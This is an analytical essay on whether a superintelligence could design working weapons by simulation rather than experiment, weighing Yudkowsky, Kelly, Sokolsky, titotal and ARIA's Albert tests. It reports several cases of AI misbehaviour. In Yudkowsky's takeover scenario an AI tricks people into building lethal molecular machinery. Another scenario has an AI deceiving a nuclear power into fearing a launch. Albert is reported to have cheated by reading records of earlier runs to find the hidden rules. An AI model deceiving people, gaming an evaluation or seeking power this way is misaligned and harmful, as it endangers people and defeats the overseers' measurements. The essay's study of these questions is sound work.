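# Whether superintelligence could invent new weapons by simulation rather than experiment

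## What is claimed, and what would have to be true?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much such a system could do by thought alone. Some, most prominently the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that it could work out enough physics and chemistry from little data to design a new weapon that works on the first attempt. Others answer that an AI, like any inventor, would have to build things, watch them fail and try again. The main point in dispute is simulation, which means calculating what a physical system would do instead of building it and watching.

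### Laws, models and experiments

A law is a rule that holds for every system of some kind. Newton's laws of motion and gravity, for example, apply to every ball thrown straight up. Initial conditions are the facts about a particular case, here the height and speed at which the ball leaves the hand. Together, the laws and the initial conditions determine what happens next. If the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, and gravity reduces its upward speed by 9.8 metres per second every second, it returns to the hand after 2 × 10 / 9.8, or about 2.04 seconds.

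That sum rests on a model, a simplified description that keeps some features of the real thing and leaves out others, in this case the air. Air drag brings a foam ball back in less than 2.04 seconds. An experiment, which here means throwing the ball and timing it, would show this at once, but more careful arithmetic with the same model never would.

There are two ways to add air resistance back into the model. One is calibration, which means timing a few throws and adjusting a number for drag until the model reproduces them. The other is a first-principles calculation, which is far harder. It means trying to calculate the drag from the fundamental laws that govern molecules of air and foam, without fitting any number to measurements of thrown balls. The difference matters for weapons because a calibrated model depends on old experiments and deserves trust mainly in cases that resemble them,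 and nobody has yet taken measurements of a really new weapon.

### The claim

The best-known version of the idea is Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average human IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, timed so that only Earth sees the pattern. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits of data, and they have ten years to think before the next batch. By the fifth batch, the data look almost exactly as their theory predicts. They have inferred much of the physics of another universe and conclude that its inhabitants are running ours as a simulation.

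The inhabitants turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans get into their computer network, read a handful of their physics papers, solve their version of protein folding (how a chain-like molecule takes on its shape) in a century or so, and do "simulated engineering in their simulated physics". Then they trick the aliens into making the first molecular machine they designed, and it works. Yudkowsky means the humans to stand for an AI and the aliens for us. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

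The humans in the story have more to work with than its moral suggests. By the time they start building, they no longer depend on starlight, because they have read the aliens' papers and so have the results of the aliens' experiments. They also have far more time, since the events take three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about sixty billion to one. So the story describes invention without new experiments, by minds that make much better use of the old ones.

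In 2022 Yudkowsky moved the ending to present-day Earth. Nikita Sokolsky quotes the passage in *Contra EY*, a reply published a week later. In it, an AI designs molecular machinery by thought, gets unsuspecting people to make the first stage, and kills everyone with what follows. The passage mentions no test programme. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. He adds that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that people say this less often since AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted protein structures better than any earlier program.

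### "Thinkism" and its defenders

The main objection is as old as the story. Late in 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked a very similar scenario in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. Kelly accepts that machines smarter than people are possible and that they would speed up science, but he rejects the idea that intelligence alone solves problems, which he calls thinkism. He argues that no mind could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Similarly, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by thinking over every past experiment on nuclear fission. In his view simulations do not remove the need for experiments,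 because someone must check them against the things they model, and checking a simulated cell means waiting for a living one.

Kelly asserts most of this without arguing for it, and his examples involve different kinds of ignorance. Physicists use colliders to look for laws they do not yet have. Researchers who study ageing are looking for facts about how one complicated object, the body, works. With fusion, physicists know the basic laws, and the difficulty is building a machine that works. Someone could agree with Kelly about colliders and still think an AI could design a device governed by familiar physics.

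*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, separates the question of how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion from the question of whether experiments could go faster than they do now. Its evidence on the first question is partly historical. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. It also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information.

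The Napoleon result is weaker than it looks. Those who recognised him already knew his face, so the 168 bits only had to pick out one portrait from the many they remembered. This is good evidence that a mind with rich background knowledge can get by on little new data, but not that it can do so when it lacks a necessary fact. The balloon is a better example, because everything needed to make one was available for centuries before anyone put it together. A superintelligence reading today's scientific literature might well find many such inventions, though any given one might not work the first time.

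*Think Twice* proposes that an AI could choose better experiments and run them faster, in parallel, and on a smaller scale. Once experiments had confirmed part of a model, the AI could run that part millions of times faster than real life and extract rules of thumb from it. But *Think Twice* concedes that physical experiments will still be needed to verify the models. This reply to Kelly therefore defends only very quick experiments, which seems to be much less than Yudkowsky's scenario needs.

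Sokolsky addresses that gap, arguing that the scenario's "one unstated assumption" is that the AI can carry out its plan "without needing lots of trial and error like mortal human inventors do". Sokolsky compares this with how long people have taken to develop new technologies. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after the virus was sequenced, but both had decades of earlier work to draw on. Technologies without that base took much longer. By Sokolsky's count, the first mass-produced aeroplane took 27 years to develop, while 63 years passed between an early working submarine and the first one able to sink a warship, and 36 between the first synthetic mRNA vaccines and a mass-produced one. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands.

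The 30-year figure is rough. Some of these intervals include long stretches when few people were working on the technology, an objection that a commenter on the essay raises about submarines. Sokolsky also counts 40 years from relativity to the atomic bomb, but chemists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded less than seven years later. The list is decent evidence that new technologies grow out of practical experience, but we can't infer much from it about how long an AI would take to get that experience.

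Sokolsky also considers whether simulation could replace trial and error altogether. Sokolsky says this assumes that physical systems are computable, so that a perfect simulation is possible, and that the AI could run that simulation efficiently. Sokolsky doubts both assumptions and links the second to P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. These requirements are too strict, since an engineer rarely needs a perfect simulation. The commenter who objected about submarines expects an AI to find approximations suited to its own problem and to avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict. How well such shortcuts would work is an empirical question, and neither side offers measurements.

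### Why the tests matter

A group that has to build and test prototypes needs materials, a site and people, any of which can attract attention. Each failure also requires another round of manufacture. Sokolsky quotes an engineer who puts the time from raw materials to finished computer chips at roughly 14 to 24 weeks on an existing production line. Five rounds at that pace would take well over a year. If a weapon worked the first time, no earlier tests would reveal it, and other people might learn of it only when someone used it.

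National-security analysts have a related worry. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, put the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon" first among the problems in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) His example is a cyberweapon so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's defences that a single strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. In recorded remarks published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon and to plan for technological surprise by China.

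Mitre's example is a cyberweapon, which an attacker can test on copies of the target's programs, in private and at the speed of a computer. Simulation and experiment are therefore nearly the same for software, and the main thing the attacker lacks is knowledge of the enemy's real network. A physical weapon can't be tested this way. Mitre gives no example of a physical wonder weapon and does not discuss whether one could appear without tests, so the testimony lends little support to that part of the claim. Two cautions in the testimony also weigh against it: the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first, and knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it.

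Belief in the claim could do damage even if the claim is false. Mitre warns that nations' perceptions of AGI's capabilities may become as critical as the capabilities themselves, and that a misjudgement could set off pre-emptive action or an arms build-up. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models this kind of rivalry with game theory. In its simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Later versions add wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike.

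An AI might also do great harm with existing means, so an answer about simulation will not settle how dangerous AI is overall. Sokolsky accepts that an AI indifferent to its own survival could try to trick one nuclear power into believing that another was about to launch, which requires no new technology, but says this would raise existing risks only "somewhat". A commenter replies, reasonably, that this badly underplays what a tireless and well-hidden adversary could add. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand, and they would not need new physics either. Kelly ends his essay by telling readers that they can relax, but that would not follow even if he were right about everything else. Sokolsky, who shares much of Kelly's scepticism, still expects Yudkowsky's predictions to come true in the long run.

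### Four steps

The claim that a superintelligence could invent a new weapon by simulation combines four separate claims:

1. The AI knows the laws that govern the device.
2. It can compute what those laws imply for this device, with the computers and the time it has.
3. It knows the actual materials and surroundings, including their flaws, well enough to feed the right facts into the computation.
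4. The object that people or machines then build matches the design closely enough to work the first time.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. Someone may know Newton's laws perfectly but have no computer able to calculate how air flows around the ball. A fast enough computer would still give the wrong answer if nobody had measured the wind. Even if the laws, the computer and the wind measurement are all adequate, the thrower's arm may slip.

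The people in this dispute are often talking about different steps. Yudkowsky's story is mostly about learning physical laws. For a device made of ordinary matter, this may be the least contested step, because an AI today would inherit what physicists have already found. A commenter on Sokolsky's essay imagines an AI that appeared in 1760 with little knowledge and would need many experiments and much time, whereas a modern one could start out knowing about atoms. Sokolsky's argument about efficiency concerns computation. Kelly's remarks on the living cell concern facts about particular materials, and no amount of computing will supply a fact that the existing data neither contain nor imply. Sokolsky's point that the AI would depend on imperfect human hands concerns the building step.

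The claim requires all four steps to hold, so it can be doubtful even if each step is likely. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be about 66 per cent. This calculation can also understate the chance of success, because a designer who knows that one step is weak can choose a device that depends little on it, for instance by leaving wide margins for error or using only materials that others have measured thoroughly.

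It also matters whether "without experiment" means no new tests at all or allows a few that are small and quick enough to escape notice. Most of the danger would remain even if the AI had to run those few tests.

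## How much physics could be inferred from very little data?

The first of the four steps is knowing the laws that govern the device. Yudkowsky uses a webcam pointed at a falling apple as an example of how little evidence this might take.

### The falling apple

The superintelligence in *That Alien Message* is Bayesian, which means that it assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. By the third frame in Yudkowsky's example, it is considering general relativity, Einstein's account of gravity as a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that it might still find Newton's older theory, in which masses pull on one another with a force, more probable. He adds that one frame might be enough for it to consider general relativity if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

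His first reason is that the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense, so a fast mind could find them by searching through simple possibilities. His second is that mathematicians tend to work out the necessary ideas before anyone has a use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later needed.

The story shows how he thinks such an inference would go. Each batch of starlight is a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. Within hours people notice that the message nearly repeats from the 16,385th bit, one row after the start. They guess that it is a picture, then find that neighbouring cells match better in one direction than in the other, which they would not expect of an ordinary picture. After ten years, the two remaining theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes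 a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change by fixed local rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid confirm the projection theory.

Even in the story, a whole civilisation thought for ten years and could not decide between two theories until it received 128 new bits of data. The third grid then forces a major revision, because measuring an acceleration requires observations at three moments.

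### How much one bit can do

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a share p of the probability predict that the next bit will be a 1, and the rest predict a 0. The bit has probability p of being a 1, which would rule out the other 1 − p, and probability 1 − p of being a 0, which would rule out p. The expected share ruled out is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half.

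Twenty bits of data can pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, if each bit rules out half of those that remain. If the remaining hypotheses all predict the same next bit, observing it rules out none of them.

Yudkowsky measures human scientists against the ideal of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 1/2^L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method throws out every program whose output disagrees with the data so far. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

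A predictor of this kind would learn fast. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a bound showing that if some program of L bits generates the whole sequence, the predictor makes at most about 1.4 × L mistakes, however long the sequence is. For a program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, that is at most about 11,000 mistakes, fewer than the number of bits in one row of the aliens' grid.

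However, no computer can carry out the method, because it would have to run every program to completion and some programs never halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. The standard answers to these two problems are that computable approximations exist and that predictors starting from different languages converge as they see more data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. Convergence would help little in the case of the apple anyway, since an AI with three frames has so little data that its conclusions will depend heavily on its initial assumptions. This fits the view that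 inductive inference has only a conditional justification, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, attributes to the Bayesian establishment.

What a real mind can learn also depends on how much it can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding the unpredictable part. This supports Yudkowsky to some extent, since a mind with more computing power could find patterns that people miss in the same starlight. But the measure counts all patterns, including those that don't help with a particular task. A video of an apple, for example, may contain a lot of structure in its colours and textures that is irrelevant to gravity.

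### Inventing a law, believing it and using it

An AI could "consider" general relativity in three senses. It could invent the theory by writing down its equations among many others. It could give the theory enough probability to affect its predictions. Or it could know enough to act on the theory, which for a designer means having the right numbers as well as the right equations. Inventing the theory takes no data, since Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory among its hypotheses before it receives any.

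In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a rebuttal that interprets Yudkowsky's claim as being about what the AI would believe. On this reading, three frames would put Newton's law near the top of the AI's ranking, and one frame of an apple plus one of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing it. Yudkowsky's own wording is weaker, since he claims only that the AI would be directly considering relativity. This weaker version is easier to defend but gives little support to the claim about weapons, because nobody can design a device around a theory that is only one candidate among others.

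### What the camera cannot see

In the rebuttal, titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal. Two pictures of an apple, turned slightly in the second, suggest that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third shows that speeds can change. After that, the amount the AI learns from each new frame falls quickly, because it can predict most of the frame from earlier ones. titotal compares these later frames to a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

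Three frames of the apple give only one value for its acceleration, and the AI would need a fourth to test whether that value stays the same. Even if more frames showed that it does, many theories predict constant acceleration. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, objects might naturally speed up unless something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship possibility is a better hint of general relativity than titotal allows, because Einstein began developing the theory from the fact that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. It would give an AI a reason to invent the theory, but no evidence that the theory is true.

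Newton's law is more specific than any of these. Under Newton's law, the pull comes from mass and weakens with the square of the distance. The centre of the Earth is more than 6,000 kilometres away, so a fall of one metre hardly changes that distance. If the pull weakened with the cube of the distance instead, the apple would end the fall only 26 nanometres (billionths of a metre) from its position under Newton's law.

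Newton's law also implies that two apples attract each other, but titotal's rebuttal gets some of the figures wrong. The force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The rebuttal gives 2 × 10⁻¹², apparently because titotal reused the figure for the force without dividing by the mass. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not five days as titotal claims.

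Even with the corrected numbers, each apple would move only 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds, far too little for a webcam to detect. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational force between the two apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

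Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is just as hard to find. Newton's theory leaves 43 arcseconds per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree, of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit unexplained (titotal gives 38 arcseconds). Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to photograph it. At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about 7 parts in 10 billion, or 0.7 nanometres in a one-metre fall. The comparison of these effects below assumes a picture one metre across and 1,000 pixels wide, so each pixel covers a millimetre.

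| Effect | Size | Fraction of a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square or inverse-cube law, after a one-metre fall | 26 nanometres | 26 millionths |
| Movement of one apple towards another in ten seconds | 1.3 nanometres | 1.3 millionths |
| Relativity's correction to a one-metre fall | 0.7 nanometres | 0.7 millionths |

In three frames, at 30 frames per second, the apple falls only about two centimetres, and relativity's correction is then smaller than an atom. Better resolution alone would not solve the problem, because the correction is a tiny change in the apple's acceleration, and the AI has no independent figure for what that acceleration should be. It would fit Newton's theory to the value it measured. The blade of grass poses a similar problem, because its shape depends on its weight, stiffness and internal structure, none of which the picture shows.

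A longer video can sometimes make up for a poor camera. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, generated data from known formulas, added random noise, and checked whether the true formula gave the shortest combined description of formula and data. With little noise it always did. Above a certain level of noise a simpler formula gave a shorter description, and no method could have identified the true one from the data alone. They estimate that level as

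s ≈ √[V × N / (2D + (k − 1) log N)]

where N is the number of data points, V is the variance of the true formula's output, D is the extra description length of the true formula compared with a trivial one, and k is its number of parameters. The tolerable noise therefore grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much video allows nearly ten times as much noise.

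On those terms, an effect of a millionth of a pixel might be detectable. If each frame fixed the apple's position to within a hundredth of a pixel, averaging 100 million frames, about 39 days of video, would reduce the random error to that size. This works only if the errors are independent and unbiased, and errors caused by moving air are not. As titotal points out, two apples side by side may alter the airflow so that it draws them very slightly together. Averaging would not remove that effect, and an AI that knew nothing about air could mistake it for gravity.

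### Short laws and long pictures

Some readers of the rebuttal defended Yudkowsky by counting bits. One guessed that general relativity, or a quantum field theory of the kind physicists use for particles, would fit into a program of less than a kilobyte. Pictures contain megabytes of data. If a thousand bits can single out a program about a thousand bits long, a few pictures seem to hold far more information than the AI needs to infer either theory.

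A kilobyte is probably too little to hold the known laws of physics, though not absurdly so. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimates that a program for gravity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and the other forces, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. He conjectures that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, and calls these figures a quick rule-of-thumb guess. The program would include about 20 constants, such as particle masses, which physicists have had to find by experiment.

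Other readers said that titotal should have focused on the light in the picture, because the apple's fall is only a small part of the data. The light produces shadows, reflections and coloured fringes from the lens. An AI might infer the laws of electromagnetism from these, and then special relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three totals for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra give the same three totals. Even if the AI could recover the spectrum, titotal argues, it would not know about temperature, which determines the spectrum of a glowing body.

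A more serious objection is that physical laws alone do not predict pixels. A program that reproduces the picture must also specify a camera, a lens, a way of storing colours, and an apple of a certain shape in a certain light. These are called bridge rules in the discussion, and one reader argued that they take many more bits to specify than the laws do.

One possible answer, from Hutter's paper, is that a program that computes an entire universe needs only the apple's location, not a separate description of the apple. Hutter estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from the planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person from 7 billion. The total is 111 bits, about as much as 14 letters of text. But the estimate leaves out random noise and the observer's powers of perception. If chance events affected which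 apple grew and how the light fell on it, an exact reproduction of the picture would have to include their outcomes, which could take a great many bits.

The same way of counting undermines part of titotal's rebuttal, which argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, disfavours an unseen Earth some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. But Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions, and a heavy object can have a short one, since a number of that size takes fewer than 90 bits to write down.

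The reader who suggested a kilobyte for the laws replied that a megabyte might be enough for the bridge rules. If so, a long enough video could contain the necessary information, but the best explanation of the video might still not include general relativity. Hutter recommends choosing the theory that minimizes the combined length of the laws, the observer and a table of everything they fail to predict. For a clip of a falling apple, one competitor is a program that draws a shaded red ball and moves it down the screen with constant acceleration. Adding relativity to that program would not change any pixels, and if it made the program 100 bits longer, the longer program would have about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of the shorter one. One reader thinks that general relativity might be about as short as Newton's theory for a mind used to curved geometry, which would remove the penalty, but neither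 side has counted the bits.

The rebuttal also includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, with a challenge to explain how an AI could infer general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that deduced relativity from them would be wrong about how they were made. Some readers answered that an AI could also reason about the people who made the graphics, who live in a world with physics. That is possible in principle, but it makes the inference much longer and less certain.

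Even when a short program explains the data, someone has to find it. In June 2022, *Contest: An Alien Message* set out to test whether minds with limited computing power could do what Yudkowsky's story describes. Readers received a file of 2,095 numbers and had two weeks to work out what had produced it, but they needed two days. The program that generated the file began with three numbers and repeatedly applied one of two simple rules. The winner built on other readers' discovery that the file used a standard computer format for numbers, then noticed that some entries were half of earlier ones.

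A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length that took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Nobody had posted a solution beneath it by May 2024. A superintelligence might solve it easily, and a lack of answers from hobbyists is weak evidence about what is possible. Still, programs of similar length produced puzzles of very different difficulty, so an estimate of a law's length in bits is a poor guide to how much work it would take to discover.

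Yudkowsky is probably wrong if he means that an AI would believe in general relativity after three frames. But an AI that can read does not need to infer the theory this way. titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained than the one with the webcam, and could look up general relativity and the other known laws on Wikipedia. It might need new experiments to find a final theory of physics, but designing a device made of ordinary matter does not require such a theory. The AI would still have to compute what the known laws imply for that device.

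## Have AI systems found laws they were not taught?

Yudkowsky's falling apple is a claim about how far intelligence can make up for missing data. In 2026 several groups tried to measure this by hiding laws from AI systems and seeing whether the systems could find them. The results also matter when designing with an unfamiliar material, because an AI could look up the known laws, but the material's behaviour may follow rules that nobody has written down.

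### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of general intelligence. The test would train a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) only on what people knew up to 1911, then check whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), citing an article in *Nature*, reports that several teams have since trained models on old texts, and that the results still fall far short of Einstein's.

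The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the model could read Einstein's starting point, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which he had in 1907 and had published by 1911. Finding the equations would still be hard. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right ones but dropped them, wrongly thinking that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The test therefore mostly measures whether an AI can work out the consequences of a principle that someone else supplied.

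In one proposed version of the test, a panel of experts would also act as the AI's research assistants. If the AI asked for an experiment that people of the period could have run, the panel would give it the result. An AI could pass this version and still depend on experiments as much as Einstein's contemporaries did.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set an earlier cutoff, using only text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version of the model, lists 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla first trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on physics texts, and finally rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. If the source of the rewards has knowledge of modern physics, the rewards can give the model hints of the right answers.

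Hla's prompts described findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. It is also fairly close to Newton's older theory that light is a stream of particles, which the model may well have read about. Most of the model's attempts failed, and it tended to imitate the language of old physics without connecting phenomena.

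This failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The model can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words, including the question and its own reasoning. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 700 times as much text as Hla used. Old text is also scarce. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, less than a fiftieth of the Llama 3 total.

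If a model did produce general relativity, the result would be hard to interpret too, because its training data might have included the theory in a mislabelled file. Nick Levine, who helped to build the 1930 model, and colleagues found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because libraries misdate documents and digital copies mix old text with new.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, as when Einstein gave a new meaning to Hendrik Lorentz's existing equations. The test used three episodes from history and two invented ones. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names in place, but only 48 per cent of the time with the names disguised, which is about what guessing would give. Relativity was the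 exception, at 100 per cent throughout, because one of its formulas is recognisable even with different letters. Memory of history can't fully explain the results, because names also raised the score on the invented episodes, from 25 to 83 per cent. The model seems to have relied on what the words meant too.

### Albert and its invented worlds

Another way to rule out memory is to invent the laws. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, did this with a system called Albert, which Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference (working out what causes what). Each has about five rules that do not hold on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so they stay out of later models' training data.

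Albert runs a language model in several roles. An Explorer takes initial measurements. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. A Director picks one to test, a Technician runs the experiment, and the cycle repeats. When the records grow too long, a Chronicler condenses them. Each world has three to six instruments, all software mock-ups. The Director can submit a theory at any time, and after 24 hours it has to submit the best one so far.

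ARIA ran each language model three times in each world and kept the best run. These were the results for the two newest models:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal inference | all but one | all |
| Ecology | 3 at most | 3 at most |
| Genetics | 3 at most | 3 at most |
| Physics | 3 at most | 3 at most |

Out of about 25 rules, GPT-5.5 found no more than 18 and Gemini 3.5 Flash no more than 16. No model found every rule in ecology, genetics or physics. But scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both models are now out of date. As of August 2026, ARIA had posted no scores for newer models, so the table is best read as a minimum for what AI can do today.

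The scoring is generous in two ways. It counts only the best of three runs, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world completely would get full marks for it about 70 per cent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). ARIA also doesn't deduct marks for wrong rules. That is reasonable in a first test of discovery, but a designer who believed five true rules and three false ones could easily build something that did not work.

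In early runs, Albert sometimes cheated by looking through the records of previous attempts to find the rules, so ARIA isolated each run. ARIA also acknowledges another possible leak, since worlds that AI models help to create may suit AI models.

Even so, Albert's discovery of all five rules of an alien chemistry is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange what they have read. Albert found the rules by running experiments, so the result doesn't show that an AI can do without them. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) says Albert had to discover the rules "through trial and error".

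No amount of intelligence would have removed that need altogether. Suppose that each of five rules could take any of 1,000 forms, giving 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible worlds. If every experiment gave one of 100 distinguishable readings, seven experiments could tell apart at most 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, of them, so even a perfect reasoner might need an eighth. A good reasoner could get close to that minimum where a poor one ran thousands of experiments, but it could not work out which world Albert is in by logic alone, because all of them are equally consistent.

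The law-finding score does not count experiments, so it doesn't show how close Albert came to such a minimum. In a second ARIA test, each experiment lowered Albert's score. The task was to mix 40 base compounds, which interact in unexpected ways, into the best possible material. ARIA tried letting Albert write and run its own programs, with each program counting as one experiment, and letting it keep notes on good strategies between runs. Neither made much consistent difference over 50 runs per setting, and the programs sometimes led to long debugging sessions. This is weak evidence that extra computing did not replace measurements, though a more capable AI might have written better programs.

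### Can a language model "jump"?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that more computing power and more old text would not be enough to overcome the obstacle. The paper divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a known case, as when someone calculates how long an apple will take to fall. Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation, which may be an unseen fact or a new rule.

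According to Zahavy, language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but general relativity required abduction. The only known anomaly in Newton's theory was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed that on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Learning by reducing prediction errors would therefore not have led a system to change the theory. Einstein could not have deduced his axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of this because they have only words. He suggests giving them world models, which are simulated environments where an AI can act and see what happens.

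Hla's model failed roughly as this argument predicts, but it was so small that it would probably have failed anyway. Albert's chemistry results count against a broad reading of the argument, because its Theorist had to propose explanations that fitted no known chemistry. They don't contradict the narrower point about Einstein, because Albert could compare every hypothesis with fresh measurements and so had many errors to learn from.

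The history gives the narrower point less support than Zahavy suggests. Einstein had no large prediction error to correct, but he did have a contradiction: Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, which special relativity does not allow. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice such a conflict. Einstein also had evidence that the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity pulls on agree to about one part in a billion. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence, while general relativity explains it. An AI that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as wrong predictions could have started there. Zahavy's claim is also limited to language models, and a superintelligence may not be one.

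Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of AI in science. In their rough outline, human physics went from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to finding formulas that fit the data, as Kepler did for planetary motion, and then to building theories on principles, as Newton and Einstein did. They think AI is moving in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON searched data for explicit formulas, while the best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very well without giving any law.

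An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues shows a risk of relying on prediction alone. They gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them. Like a calibrated model, such a model deserves little trust when applied to a device unlike anything in its data.

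Shalyt and colleagues say the reversal reflects what people have chosen to build and is not a law of AI development. Some of their examples do not fit it. They credit language models with new formulas in particle physics in 2026, and Albert's whole output consists of explicit rules. Their claim about the highest level has held up better. They sort discoveries into new solutions and devices (category A), new equations or laws (B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (C), and they find no AI discovery in category C. They attribute this to a lack of judgement about which ideas are worth years of work. Physicists seldom write this judgement down, so AI has little chance to learn it.

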